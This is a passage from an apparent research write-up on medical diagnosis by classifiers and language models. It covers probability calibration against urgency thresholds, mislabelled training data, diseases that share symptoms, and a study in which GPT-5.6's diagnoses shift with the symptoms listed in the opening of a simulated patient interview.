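which means above 2.5%. If a patient's probability is 2% before chest pain is known, the likelihood ratio of 1.54 quoted earlier raises it to only 3%. That small shift is enough to change what the doctor should do. A rise in the probability of reflux from 20% to 50% might change nothing that evening.

A classifier shouldn't output a higher probability for a condition because the condition is dangerous. If it inflated the probability of acute coronary syndrome to 40% to alert the doctor, nobody could combine that figure with other evidence or use it for a patient for whom testing carries different risks. It is better to check the probability against medical frequencies and separately check whether the system recommends urgent care at the right threshold.

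Training labels can mix up how probable a disease is with how important it is to exclude. A doctor may write "rule out heart attack" at the top of a list because it is the first thing to exclude. If a developer treats the first entry as the most probable disease, the classifier will learn probabilities that are too high for emergencies, and its response to chest pain will look exaggerated compared with the published ratios.

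Systems also make errors in the other direction. *CLIMB* cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that doctors agreed were emergencies. This figure doesn't show whether the system underestimated the probability of a dangerous disease or gave too little weight to the harm. A developer would need to know which, because the first error calls for better predictions and the second for a lower threshold for recommending emergency care.

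### Symptoms shared by two diseases

A softmax classifier treats every patient as having exactly one disease. Patients can have two, and this changes the right response to a shared symptom. Suppose diseases A and B each affect 10% of patients independently, each causes breathlessness with probability 0.8, and other causes produce it with probability 0.05. Breathlessness then raises the probability of each disease from 10% to 42%, and the probability of having both from 1% to 5%. If a test confirms B, the probability of A falls to 12%, because B is enough to explain the breathlessness. A classifier whose probabilities sum to one can raise A and B together, but it can't represent the probability that the patient has both.

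In September 2026, *CLIMB* tested how shared symptoms affect diagnosis by the language model GPT-5.6. It merged DDXPlus records to create patients with two equally severe diseases. The diseases came from 21 pairs that share a fairly specific symptom, one listed for at most 10 of the 49 diseases. The main analysis covered 97 patients.

GPT-5.6 interviewed each simulated patient twice, asking up to 20 questions each time, and then listed every disease it diagnosed. The patient's full record was the same both times, but the opening differed. Both openings began with the first finding of disease A, followed in one by two symptoms that belong only to A and in the other by two that A shares with disease B.

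| | Opening with A's own symptoms | Opening with shared symptoms | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B named | 37% | 51% | +13 (4 to 24) |
| Both named | 27% | 32% | +5 (−4 to 14) |

The rate at which GPT-5.6 named A changed by −4 points (interval −12 to 4). The shared symptoms therefore made it more likely to find B, but there is no clear evidence that it found both diseases more often. About 8 of the 13 extra points for B came from interviews in which it named B but missed A.

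As a control, the researchers gave 65 of the patients a third opening, with two symptoms that belong only to B. GPT-5.6 named B 17 points more often with these symptoms than with A's own. Shared symptoms raised the rate almost as much, although the comparison between shared symptoms and B's own is imprecise. GPT-5.6 also named A 12 points less often with B's symptoms. This opening contained only one finding of A instead of three, which may explain the drop, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 counts evidence for B as evidence against A.

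The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.6 treats a patient as having only one disease. If it does, symptoms of A that B doesn't share would count against B and shared symptoms would not, so GPT-5.6 would name B more often when the shared symptoms come first. The same result would follow if it evaluated each disease separately, because shared symptoms are evidence for B.

An earlier version of the experiment failed because the language model playing the patient still reported a shared finding that the researchers had removed from the record. This problem also matters for edited notes. In the final version, the researchers left the record alone and changed only the opening. They also chose their main outcome before the full run.

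The opening generally has a strong influence on the diagnosis. In a separate test, 195 patients with two equally severe diseases each had two interviews, one starting with each disease's findings. In 65% of interviews, GPT-5.6 named the disease whose findings came first, and in 32% it named the other. Differences between the diseases can't explain this gap, because each disease came first once for every patient. In a hospital, the first line of a note depends on what the patient chose to mention and what the nurse wrote down. An investigator who adds chest pain to a note should therefore test it both as the opening complaint and later in the note.

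The shared-symptom result comes from one model and from openings that the researchers designed for the test. Merging two records only combines their findings, whereas real diseases can worsen or mask each other's symptoms. GPT-5.6 also chose its own questions after each opening, so the 13 points measure the total effect of the opening, including the effect of those questions, rather than the direct effect of the two symptoms.
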